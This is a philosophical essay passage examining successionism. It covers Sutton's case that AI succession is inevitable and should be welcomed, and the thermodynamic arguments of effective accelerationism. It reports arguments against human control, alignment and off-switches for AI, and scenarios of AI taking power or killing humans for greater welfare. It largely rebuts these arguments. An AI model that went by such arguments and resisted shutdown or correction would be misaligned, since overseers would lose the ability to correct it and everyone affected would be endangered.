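The replies so far give humans no special weight, but some philosophers say that humans are allowed to favor other humans. Bernard Williams defended this view in "The Human Prejudice", a posthumous essay published in 2006. He denied that caring specially about humans requires thinking that they are important to the universe. In his view, there is no cosmic standpoint from which we could be important or unimportant. Humans matter to other humans, he thought, and the fact that someone is human is an ordinary reason to help them, whether or not they are clever or rational.

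Williams imagined aliens who are kind, fair-minded and well informed. They study us and conclude that this part of the universe will never be much better until they remove us. We might find nothing wrong with their conclusion as an impartial judgement, but Williams thought we would still have to decide which side to be on.

Sigal Samuel makes a related point in Vox, asking successionists who say we should give way to a more valuable species to whom it is more valuable. Value is always value to someone, she writes, and "we're valuable to us". If she is right, nobody can claim on behalf of the cosmos that humans have a duty to step aside. But an AI that valued itself could say the same about its own kind, so her point would not settle a conflict between humans and AI. Nor would it show that someone who cares more about digital minds than about humanity is mistaken, only that he speaks for himself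 and not for the cosmos.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends preferring humans in more personal terms. She concedes that a theory on which only biological humans have moral value would be hard to justify. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, and she regards this preference as part of her biology, like her preference for her family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She would understand someone who took comfort in the survival of AI if human extinction were unavoidable, but she objects to people who would choose extinction when they could avoid it.

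Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation comes from the one before and approves of the next, and she compares this to the evolution of humans from chimpanzees. She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. The chimpanzees have lost something that the llamas' goodness does not make up for.

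One objection is that a preference can be natural without being one we should act on. Biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, which most of us try to resist. Panickssery's defenders can reply that people who think carefully about their love for their families usually still approve of it, while the urge to hurt rivals conflicts with most of the other things they want.

People also love family members they aren't biologically related to, such as adopted children. Some people might come to love an artificial successor as they would a grandchild, and Panickssery's argument gives them no reason to stop. But if they build it and it displaces everyone, they will also have made that choice for people who don't share their feelings.

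### The alien fleet

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion without relying on kinship. In his thought experiment, scientists detect an enormous alien fleet on its way to Earth and intercept messages showing that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander asks whether we should defeat them if we found a clever way to do it, perhaps with a microbe or a computer virus.

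Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans. Alexander thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is more advanced, and adds that if the aliens want to kill us, "they're not as superior to us as they think".

These rights would protect any species. If a human fleet set out to exterminate a peaceful planet of conscious robots, then by Alexander's reasoning we should side with the robots. Williams's question about which side we are on might still lead us to favour the humans, though loyalty does not oblige anyone to help with a massacre. Alexander's argument is therefore less open to the charge of speciesism than Williams's or Panickssery's. For the same reason, it can't show that humans deserve any preference over an AI that respects their rights.

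A successionist might object to the remark about superiority. Humans kill billions of animals and still think themselves superior to them, so perhaps a superior AI could kill us. But greater intelligence or power gives no right to kill, and if "superior" means morally better, our treatment of animals is poor evidence that we are superior to anything.

A utilitarian AI that kills humans to raise total welfare is a harder case. Alexander would say it is violating our rights, even if its calculation is correct. The thought experiment can help readers discover what they believe, though it can't prove him right. Someone who would use the microbe even after learning that the aliens would get more out of the Earth than we do probably doesn't accept total welfare as the only standard.

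An AI successor might also differ from the fleet by not using force. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by a peaceful AI. Panickssery would still object, because the llamas in her story are peaceful too.

### Whether loyalty to humanity resembles racism

Successionists can reply that racists have also appealed to loyalty, and that people have for centuries excused cruelty and exclusion as looking after their own kind. If loyalty does not justify a preference for white people, why should it justify a preference for humans? Panickssery's argument seems especially vulnerable to this reply, because a tendency to favour one's own group may be natural too.

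Alexander answers the charge of speciesism with an analogy to the English colonization of North America. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting the colonists to wipe out her people. Wanting one's people to survive is different from wanting them to rule over or drive out others.

His answer works when the newcomers come to kill, but some racists complain of replacement when nobody is attacking them. A nationalist may object to immigrants because he wants his own ethnic group to remain the majority, and say, like Panickssery, that he just wants his kind to continue. We can reply that the immigrants have the same moral standing as he does, and that he loses none of his rights when they live next door and have children. If conscious AIs already lived peacefully among us, a human who wanted them gone merely because they were AIs would be in much the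 same position.

Someone who opposes building a successor differs from the nationalist in two ways. Immigrants already exist and exclusion would harm them, while nobody has yet built the successor. The nationalist also keeps his vote and his property when immigrants arrive, whereas humans who had lost their leading place to AI might keep neither. The first difference would disappear once conscious AIs existed, so a preference for humans is easier to justify before then. People who hold this preference therefore have a reason to want a decision about conscious AI before companies build it.

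Williams also replied that racists seldom treat skin colour as a reason in itself. They usually rely on beliefs about other people's intelligence or character, and lose their justification when those beliefs turn out to be false. Someone who says "he's a human being" is not relying on any such belief. His account fits many racists, but a person could prefer his own race without believing anything false about others, and most of us would still condemn him for acting on that preference.

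A better answer is to limit what loyalty allows. A mother may spend her savings on her own child's education even when a stranger's child needs the money more, but she may not steal from the stranger's child. An employer who hires only members of his own race also goes too far, by denying other people a fair chance at a job. Within similar limits, loyalty to humanity would let people decline to create a successor, but it would not let them torture a conscious AI or ignore its interests just because it isn't human.

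### The consent of people now alive

Even a peaceful succession raises the question of who has agreed to it. Samuel writes in Vox that most people are "definitely not okay" with human extinction. The successionists she met knew this, and let her attend their symposium only if she quoted nobody by name except the main speakers. The public can't agree to a plan that its supporters will discuss only anonymously, though they may have had good personal reasons for privacy. If a few of them succeeded, they would have decided for about 8 billion people.

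One biologist at the gathering told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make it through the change. Everyone else would have an obvious reason to reject the idea, whatever they thought about AI's moral standing.

It isn't clear what would count as agreement. A majority can vote for a tax that the minority must also pay, but it cannot consent to the minority's death. Even a vote to hand over power peacefully would bind children and people not yet born if nobody could reverse it. The least troubling case would be a slow population decline because people freely chose to have no children. We would still need to know that their choices were free, because a superintelligence might be very good at persuading people to make them.

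Neither industrialisation nor the succession of generations is a good precedent for going ahead without everyone's consent, though an advocate of fast development could cite both. Industrialisation did great harm to many workers who had no say in it, and succession by AI would be a still larger change. Old people have no veto over the world their grandchildren make, but they keep their rights when a younger generation takes over, and they usually helped to raise the people who replace them.

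People who demand consent don't have to believe that humans matter more than AIs. If conscious AIs existed, the same principle would forbid humans from deleting or altering them without their consent.

### Samuel's new humanism

Samuel thinks that opponents of successionism also need a positive vision. Successionists say what humanity should become, and she believes the usual humanist reply avoids that question. Her example is Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which urges people to "remain profoundly human". In her view, such humanists base human value on fixed traits, and accept technology that cures disease but not technology that enhances people.

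She objects that humans have always been changing. Farming changed what our ancestors ate, which changed the shape of their jaws, and algorithms are now changing how we pay attention. She therefore wants a humanism that accepts that the species will change and helps people decide which changes to embrace or refuse.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also calls for a new humanism. In *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she accepts that classical humanism was speciesist, and adds that its ideal human was gendered and racialised. She says classical humanists admired a rational individual who determines his own life entirely, and neglected the care and concern that hold communities together. But she doesn't think that humans are "something to be cast aside".

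Vallor's concession strengthens the humanist position. If humans matter because they are the most rational beings on Earth, a superintelligence would have a better claim to matter than they do. Valuing people for their relationships with one another avoids this problem, because a more intelligent machine would not make those relationships matter less to the people in them.

Humanists who allow change still have to decide where, if anywhere, it should stop. People could approve a long series of small alterations that ended with no biological humans. Panickssery has considered editing herself gene by gene into her own distant descendant, and thinks she might accept it if she could reflect on and endorse each step. A patient transhumanist might agree with her and with most of what Samuel says. A successionist who wants people to hand the world to a new AI could not agree, because the people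 it displaced would have had no chance to approve the steps.

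## Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and should be welcomed

Richard Sutton has given his views on AI in lectures and recorded interviews over several years, so it is much easier to establish what he said and when than it is for Page, whose views are known mainly from other people's memories. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that exploit growing computer power keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge. He does not run a large AI company. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he spends his days programming and regards philosophy as a hobby.

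### What he has said since 2015

In January 2015 Sutton gave a talk at a conference in Puerto Rico. The outline in his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, ends with "The hard problem: Sharing power". He was presumably already thinking about how people and machines would share power, which is different from people giving it up.

By 2023 Sutton was arguing explicitly for succession. In June he told a conference in Toronto that people should not resist the rise of AI, and suggested that AI agents might one day assert their place as our "successors", according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* The next month he gave a keynote in Shanghai called "AI Succession". In *Import AI 340*, Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its thesis as that machines will surpass us and then take over as the main force behind progress. Clark added that Sutton did not claim the machines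 would kill anyone. Sutton expected a "comfortable retirement" for humanity if people managed the transition carefully.

Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton in August 2024 for a podcast series on worthy successors. The episode was titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton made a similar point a year later, when he said that most people have never had much influence over what happens in the world.

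He returned to the subject several times in 2025. In Singapore in June, he predicted that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create and would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). At a reinforcement learning conference that year, he again started from the view that such agents are coming and will be good for the world, according to the blogger galtay. On 11 September, back in Shanghai, he listed four premises about the future of AI, which *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises. Later that month he explained them at greater length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

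His message has changed little since. The abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave at UCLA in February 2026, repeats that AI is the next big step in the development of the universe and that people should avoid controlling it out of fear. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports on his lecture at MIT that May about superintelligence and the architecture he thinks could produce it.

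### The four-part argument

Sutton gives his fullest statement in Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. His argument that succession is inevitable has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
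4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either digital intelligence or "augmented humans" will succeed us. His prediction could therefore come true if people who had enhanced themselves with AI took over from people who hadn't, without new AI systems replacing anybody. A transhumanist who dislikes successionism could accept all four of his premises.

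The first premise is true today, but governments can stop a technology without agreeing about how to run the world. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to negotiate and enforce, because there is more profit and military advantage to be gained from AI than there was from refrigerants. That makes a ban unlikely, though not impossible, and succession is inevitable only if the premise stays true until superintelligence arrives.

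Sutton seems to treat the matter as open. In Singapore he urged his audience to resist calls for centralised control, which they would hardly need to do if such control were impossible. He could reply that centralised control would eventually fail but do harm in the meantime. Openmind, a research institute he co-founded in 2023, gives its results away so that no country can control them. If it succeeds, his first premise will be a little more secure.

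The second premise, that people will come to understand intelligence, has no deadline, so slow progress can't refute it. BetaKit reports that Sutton had put the chance of something resembling human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Since brains are physical objects, it's reasonable to expect that people will understand intelligence eventually, if civilisation lasts long enough. But they may build a superintelligence first. Sutton told Patel that nobody really knows what information large language models have taken in. He considers these models a dead end because they imitate people rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. If he is wrong and they lead to superintelligence, the succession he predicts could still happen, but people would be handing power to something they didn't understand.

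For the third premise, Sutton can point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and kept improving after it reached human level. He also argues that a digital mind could pass what it learns to its copies, whereas every child has to learn about the world from the beginning. An AI that learned only as well as a person might therefore soon know far more than any person. However, most of what people do lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game, and Sutton accepts that the world is too large for an agent to learn everything in advance. This may slow progress past human level, but it's hard to see why progress would stop exactly there unless people decided to stop it, which takes us back to the first premise.

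The fourth premise, that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power, is the most doubtful. The best evidence for it is that humans dominate other animals, largely because we are more intelligent. Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. The cleverest people in a country seldom govern it, and many of the richest inherited their money. Power also depends on armies, laws and property. A superintelligence might get around all of these, but whether it would try depends on its goals. Bostrom has argued that resources are useful for almost any goal, which supports Sutton. An AI with the goal of leaving important decisions to humans would be an exception, and many alignment researchers hope to build one.

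Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who debated Sutton in Toronto, objected to treating intelligence as a matter of dominance. He said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is too strong, since humans have wiped out many species, though rarely on purpose. Sutton answered that he too wanted to avoid dominance, but this doesn't weaken his premise that the most intelligent end up with the power.

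Sutton told Patel that the four premises seem "clear and sure to happen". If each were instead 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. That would be high enough to justify a great deal of preparation, but well short of inevitable. According to Rifat, the Toronto speakers even agreed that individual decisions can be consequential and that history has had unforeseen downturns.

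### From a prediction to a welcome

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the successor's arrival would be good, because none of them is about what it values or how it treats anyone. They would still be true if the successor were cruel, or if it felt nothing and filled the galaxy with paperclips. Sutton accepts this: he told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that he was only trying to be realistic and to ask how we should feel about it.

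The UCLA abstract goes straight from the idea that AI is the universe's inevitable next step to the conclusion that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage may be a sensible response to something we can't avoid, but pride is sensible only if the thing is also good. If a town's residents learn that the river will certainly flood in spring, for example, they should carry their furniture upstairs, but they have no reason to be proud of the flood.

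Horror at succession may be useful even if succession is inevitable. The comfortable retirement Sutton describes depends on careful management, so he must think that people can affect how succession goes, and fear of a bad succession might make them careful. Horror would be pointless, and would only make people miserable, if nothing about succession could change.

He therefore needs other reasons for welcoming succession. One is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that creating intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He has called understanding intelligence "one of the few great goods in the universe", according to *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile by Amii, the Alberta institute that he advises. This may well be a reason to study intelligence, but it is a weaker reason to hand over power to what the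 research produces, since biologists can understand a virus without releasing it.

### AI as humanity's children

Sutton often compares AI to children. When David A. Price interviewed him for a 2025 essay in *The Wall Street Journal*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints the exchange). He thinks people who discuss AI often assume that we should want to control it.

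No decent parent would want the button, partly because the child's life matters and partly because parents have other protections. A child is weaker than his parents for many years and grows up with roughly the same feelings as other people. If he turns violent as an adult, the police can arrest him. A superintelligence might have none of these limits. If a child could make a million copies of himself and no police force could hold him, at least his neighbours would want a button. Turning off an AI may also be unlike killing a child, because its owners may be able to restart it exactly where it stopped.

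In the Patel interview, Sutton says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to decide that they are not us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. But if it is a choice, we can't use the comparison with offspring to determine whether pride or horror is the right response, because people could choose to regard even a murderous successor as their offspring.

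Patel similarly objected that the Nazis were human, yet we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He said that calling AIs our offspring would not remove the worry that entities we don't fully understand might gain so much power so quickly. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He added that how people feel about change depends on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad".

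The reply about influence does not answer Patel. People under a dictatorship may have no say in who rules, but they will care very much whether the next dictator is worse. Sutton's low opinion of the present is more relevant, because someone in a bad situation has less to lose. But a bad situation can become much worse, and most people who find the world unsatisfactory still want to keep living in it.

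### The next stage of the universe

Sutton also asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe" rather than a human one. From there he sees four great stages: dust formed stars, stars produced planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing what makes them intelligent. Designers who understand a mind can change it much faster, and the minds they design can design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting the transition from replicators to designed entities.

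He presents this as a history of the cosmos, unlike the founders of effective accelerationism, who argue from thermodynamics. His division of that history is open to question, because evolution also produced parts of the living world that work very differently from one another, and someone else could divide the past into three stages or ten. Even if his four stages are the right ones, the argument has the same problem as Page's appeal to what is natural, which is that a later stage need not be better than an earlier one. For example, the Sun will swell in a few billion years and probably destroy the Earth, and that will also be a major stage.

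People can design a mind without understanding it, which also weakens Sutton's reason for pride. He wants AIs to learn mainly from their own experience. Their designers would understand how they learn, but might know little about what they had learned or what they would do with it. Sutton himself says that parents are in a similar position.

When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he added, "I think it would be OK". This is his clearest acceptance of extinction, but it is conditional. He did not claim that humans are holding the universe back, or that an AI wanting to kill us would be a good judge of whether we were. As with the utilitarian AI discussed earlier, a person can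 object to the killing without thinking human DNA is sacred.

Landymore's *Futurism* article *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* accuses people like Sutton of inconsistency, because they treat humans as expendable but also give them an important cosmic role as the stepping stone to AI. The two ideas are compatible, since something can be vital at first and expendable later, like the first stage of a rocket. Landymore has a stronger objection when he asks why producing AI should be a cosmic imperative at all. Sutton's four stages describe a sequence, and he would need a separate argument to show that anyone has a duty to continue it.

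### Slaves, citizens and successors

In Toronto, Sutton argued that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and asked who would have the authority to decide which human goals an AI should serve. He thought some systems, such as self-driving cars, should remain tools. But he thought it might be fitting in some contexts to regard AIs as citizens, who pursue their own goals and live peacefully with people whose goals differ.

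This argument has force if an AI can suffer or has hopes of its own, but it supports coexistence much better than succession. Citizens have duties as well as rights. Freed slaves were owed liberty and equal treatment, but that did not require everyone else to hand control of society over to them.

Sutton's fourth premise also makes it hard to see how the arrangement could last. If the most intelligent gain resources and power over time, AI citizens would eventually stop being humans' equals. Humans would then depend on AIs to respect their rights, much as Sutton now wants AIs to be able to depend on humans, and he cannot assume that AIs would do so. A person who takes both the wrong of slavery and the fourth premise seriously has a reason to avoid creating such minds until somebody knows how they would behave.

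### Cooperation instead of control

By 2025 a political argument against centralised control had become central to Sutton's talks. BetaKit reports that at a conference in Edmonton he listed calls to pause AI, to align it with people's goals and to limit its computing power as forms of such control. He compared them to tariffs, economic sanctions and attempts to control what people say. The arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people are "eerily similar", he said, because both rely on fear. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, and in Singapore he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world".

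Sutton is right that central control has dangers. An authority able to stop AI research everywhere would need to watch many computers and people, and its leaders might abuse that power or refuse to give it up. Critics who want a global pause have to say how they would prevent this. But alignment does not require central control. A hundred companies could each train an AI to be honest and to refuse to help with murder, without any government telling them to. Human cooperation also relies on some control. Strangers can trade partly because courts enforce their contracts.

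A larger difficulty, which Hendrycks points out, is that reciprocity makes sense only while AIs can benefit from people. In Singapore, Sutton said that people should change the world AI lives in, rather than the AI itself, so that AI sees cooperation as natural. He observed that people who grow up where cooperation isn't rational will not cooperate. If his fourth premise is true, humans will end up with little to offer AI, so by his own reasoning it might not cooperate with them. He needs to explain why a far more powerful AI would still find it worthwhile to keep people comfortable, or would want to for some other reason.

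Patel pressed Sutton on whether people should try to influence the outcome. He said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change to expect. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good. But he warned against feeling entitled because we were here first, and thought people should concentrate on their families and their own local goals. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, since people would disagree and come into conflict.

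This modesty would apply to AI developers as well. Someone who builds a superintelligence may change the future of everyone on the planet, so their goal is not just a local one. If imposing one's plans on the world is aggressive, imposing a successor on it seems at least as aggressive.

Patel then made his own use of the comparison with children. He said that parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president, but they can raise him to be honest and decent in case he does. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents teach their children good values anyway, and that an AI could similarly learn to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton did not reject this, and suggested adding that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point.

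These concessions bring him closer to his critics than his talks suggest. Teaching an AI to be honest is a modest kind of alignment. And if succession has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is inevitable. The first premise also creates a practical problem, because in a world with no authority over AI, nobody could make sure that succession was voluntary.

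Earlier in the interview, Sutton said that an AI might send out a copy of itself to learn about a subject such as Indonesia, then absorb what the copy had learned. He warned that the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would change or destroy the AI, and he expected this to become a serious concern. It would be sensible for the AI to inspect the material before absorbing it, and Sutton does not accuse an AI that does so of acting out of fear. People who want to inspect an AI's goals before giving it power are taking the same precaution.

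### Whether succession is his fallback

Sutton believes both that AI will be an unalloyed good and that human extinction could be "OK". He expressed both views in 2025, the second in answer to a journalist's hypothetical question, and which one people hear depends partly on what they ask him. Someone who read only the 2023 summary, in which he expected humans to have a comfortable retirement, and the 2025 essay might think he had retreated, but he was already advocating succession in 2023, in a talk named after it.

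The dates of these statements are therefore evidence that Sutton did not adopt succession as a fallback. He had already set out his case for it when Patel raised the possibility of bad successors. The 2015 slides leave some room for doubt, because "sharing power" might describe an earlier hope for coexistence that he later gave up. But the slides don't claim that intelligence makes an AI kind, so they don't show him moving from that belief to succession, as a fallback would require. On this evidence, succession has been his starting point since at least 2023.

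Sutton expects humans to fare reasonably well. He told BetaKit that people who predict doom are "out of line" and that their concerns are overblown, and in Shanghai he said that human flourishing, like AI's, could come from decentralised cooperation. He bases this expectation on careful management and an environment that rewards cooperation. He does not claim that AI will be benevolent, and his theory of intelligence gives him no basis for that claim. Following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel asked what reward a general AI would pursue, Sutton said that the reward function is "arbitrary". It might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts, though he thought there should also be some reward for understanding the world. This view is very close to the orthogonality thesis.

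Sutton also can't easily rely on AI absorbing kindness from human writing, as Dalrymple does. He recently co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the lab aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". If he succeeds, these agents will be shaped less by human culture than today's language models are. Their treatment of people would then depend mostly on the rewards their designers chose and on whether cooperating with humans still benefited them.

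## Effective accelerationism's appeal to thermodynamics

Sutton divides the history of the universe into stages and invites people to be proud of the next one. The founders of effective accelerationism go further, claiming that the laws of physics favour the growth of intelligence and that people should speed it up. Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord set out the argument in a July 2022 newsletter, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They called the text quickly assembled notes, so it would be unfair to expect the rigour of a scientific paper, but it is the fullest early statement of the movement's philosophy.

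The argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out, and it rises when an engine burns the petrol and warms the air. In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Life and intelligence are cases of this tendency, and so are companies and markets.
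3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and accelerate it.
5. Intelligence has no special tie to biology, and will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars.

Established physics supports part of the first step. The claims about markets and the future of the universe are mostly conjecture, and the call to follow the universe is a value judgement. The last step combines a forecast about space travel with a judgement that the human form doesn't matter.

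### What England's physics shows

Verdon and bayeslord take their first step from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who was then at MIT. England built on a formula that an earlier physicist, Gavin Crooks, had found for matter in surroundings at a steady temperature. Suppose the particles in a piece of matter move from one arrangement to another and give off an amount of heat *Q*. The formula compares the probability of that change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

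P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If the heat is ten times *kT*, the change is about 22,000 times as likely to happen forwards as backwards. This physics is sound, and is presumably why Verdon and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

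However, the formula compares a change only with its reversal. A boulder that has rolled down the north side of a hill is very unlikely to roll back up, but we can't predict from this whether the next boulder will roll north or south. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point about England's work. A path on which matter absorbs energy is more likely than its reverse, but it may still be less likely than another path from the same starting point.

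Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived an equation that does compare different outcomes. In simplified form, the relative probability of two outcomes A and B is

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = *S* + *K* + *D*

*S* is the advantage A has if more microscopic arrangements of the particles count as A. *K* reflects how easily the matter can pass between its starting point and each outcome. *D* is the extra heat the matter gives off on the way to A, in units of *kT*, with a correction for how much that heat varies. If *S* and *K* are zero, matter tends to end up in states it reached by absorbing energy and giving it off reliably. England calls this tendency **dissipative adaptation**.

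The other terms can reverse the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. If *D* is 3 and the others are zero, A is about 20 times as likely as B. If A is also harder to reach, so that *K* is −5, A is only about one-seventh as likely as B, even though the matter would give off more heat on the way to A than on the way to B.

*D* also measures heat given off in the past, and a state that took a lot of energy to reach doesn't necessarily use a lot afterwards. Marsh describes a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which a simple chemical system absorbed a great deal of energy and ended in states less able to absorb it than its earlier ones. So even in a model that England helped to build, matter can adapt by becoming less able to absorb energy, which is the opposite of what e/acc's argument needs.

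Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", because it is unclear how well the equation applies to actual physical systems. The equation describes matter that is acted on by an outside force and loses heat to its surroundings. The Earth, with the Sun shining on it, at least roughly fits this description, but the universe as a whole has no surroundings, so a claim about what the universe favours goes well beyond England's result.

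### From molecules to markets

Verdon and bayeslord say that dissipative adaptation explains why living things replicate. But Perunov and colleagues defined adaptation without mentioning replication so that it could apply to nonliving matter. England studied replication separately and, according to *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019), calculated how much heat a self-replicating RNA molecule gives off. This calculation doesn't show that living things exist in order to give off heat, just as calculating how much fuel a lorry burns doesn't show that its purpose is to burn fuel.

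All living things need free energy, and natural selection often favours those that obtain more of it. It can also favour those that need less. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, and a young sea squirt breaks down much of its simple brain once it settles on a rock. Brains use a lot of energy, so they evolve only where their benefits outweigh that drain. Bacteria have thrived without them for billions of years. The claim that intelligence tends to grow wherever life captures energy is therefore a conjecture.

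Verdon and bayeslord then apply the argument to the economy, calling companies and states "meta-organisms" and capitalism a form of intelligence that sends resources where they are useful. They cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. They infer that regulation slows progress by reducing variety.

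Fisher's theorem is about inherited differences in reproductive success, so it applies to companies only by analogy. The analogy also fails for the risk of human extinction, where e/acc most needs it. Thousands of start-ups can go bankrupt and leave the economy healthier because others survive and learn from their mistakes, but no one would be left to learn if one company's AI killed everyone.

Verdon and bayeslord's better argument for markets doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Regulators see only part of a complicated society and rely on simple models of it, so their rules may do unforeseen harm. A system that depends on one authority also fails badly if somebody corrupts that authority. These are serious reasons to distrust central planning, but they don't show that markets will handle a dangerous technology well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects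 that e/acc would manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system.

Limited knowledge is also a problem for acceleration. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) considers the reply that a superintelligence would build safety margins into its growth. The superintelligence would have to base those margins on past events, so an unprecedented shock could still overwhelm it. The paper also rejects stagnation as another kind of fatal fragility.

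### Why follow the universe?

Even if matter does tend towards greater intelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help, because we can't infer what should happen solely from what does happen. David Hume pointed out this gap between "is" and "ought" in the 18th century. Verdon and bayeslord need a further premise about what is good.

A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her death so that her body's nutrients can feed younger living things. An e/acc supporter could answer that the doctor has misread the universe, since a living patient captures more free energy than a dead one. But then the doctor would be treating her for her energy use, and would have no reason to continue once a machine could use the energy better.

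People also can't break the laws of thermodynamics. A government that bans advanced AI turns free energy into heat, just as a data centre does. These laws can't guide anyone's choices unless e/acc adds the claim that turning more free energy into entropy is better than turning less. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses, but nobody thinks it is that much more valuable.

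Verdon and bayeslord avoid this result by changing their terms. When they describe physics, matter converts free energy into "entropy", but when they describe the movement's aim, civilisations convert it into "utility". Utility depends on what somebody wants or needs, so the argument now relies on a value judgement about whose wants should count, which can't be derived from physics.

Verdon gave the best e/acc reply in a later interview on the podcast Manifold. He proposed persistence as the measure of good, treated pleasure and pain as rough signals of it, and summed up the choice as "accelerate or die".

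The appeal to thermodynamics can be read as practical advice: whatever people value must survive to be part of the future, and those who don't adapt will lose to those who do. This avoids Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" because it starts from what people already want. But the advice then depends on what they want to preserve. A shopkeeper who wants his shop to survive may have to modernise it, but he has no reason to pay for a supermarket next door. Similarly, someone who wants humans to survive may have reason to use AI, but not to help build their replacement. If that person's country must build it because rivals will, an agreement that slowed all of them would serve the same aim better.

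Verdon's reply can also mean that persistence is good in itself, and that pleasure and pain matter only because they help us persist. Pain probably evolved as a warning, but a doctor has good reason to relieve a dying patient's pain even when it no longer helps the patient survive. Persistence is also an odd standard for a movement that admires intelligence, since bacteria have persisted far longer than any intelligent species.

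Even someone who takes nature as a guide could reach a different conclusion from Verdon's. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* argues that life works because small, independent units pursue their own interests rather than the progress of the whole. If so, humans act more like the rest of nature when they look after their own kind than when they sacrifice themselves for the growth of intelligence.

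Natural competition may also be bad for the successors. Hendrycks notes that animals have evolved claws, armour and toxins in arms races that heavily burden both sides and often leave neither better off. AIs that evolved in the same way might live in perpetual conflict, and might suffer from it. A successionist who cares about the successors' welfare therefore has a reason to restrain competition between them.

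Some supporters seem to accept the conclusion about what people should do without being satisfied by the physics behind it. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but says that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

### Reassurance and indifference in the same text

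*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares no particular allegiance to the biological substrate and describes parts of the movement, including "Beff", as post-humanist. Verdon and bayeslord write that people will one day regard an exclusive attachment to transhumanism much as we now regard the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have appeared if each of our ancestral species had feared the new species branching off from it.

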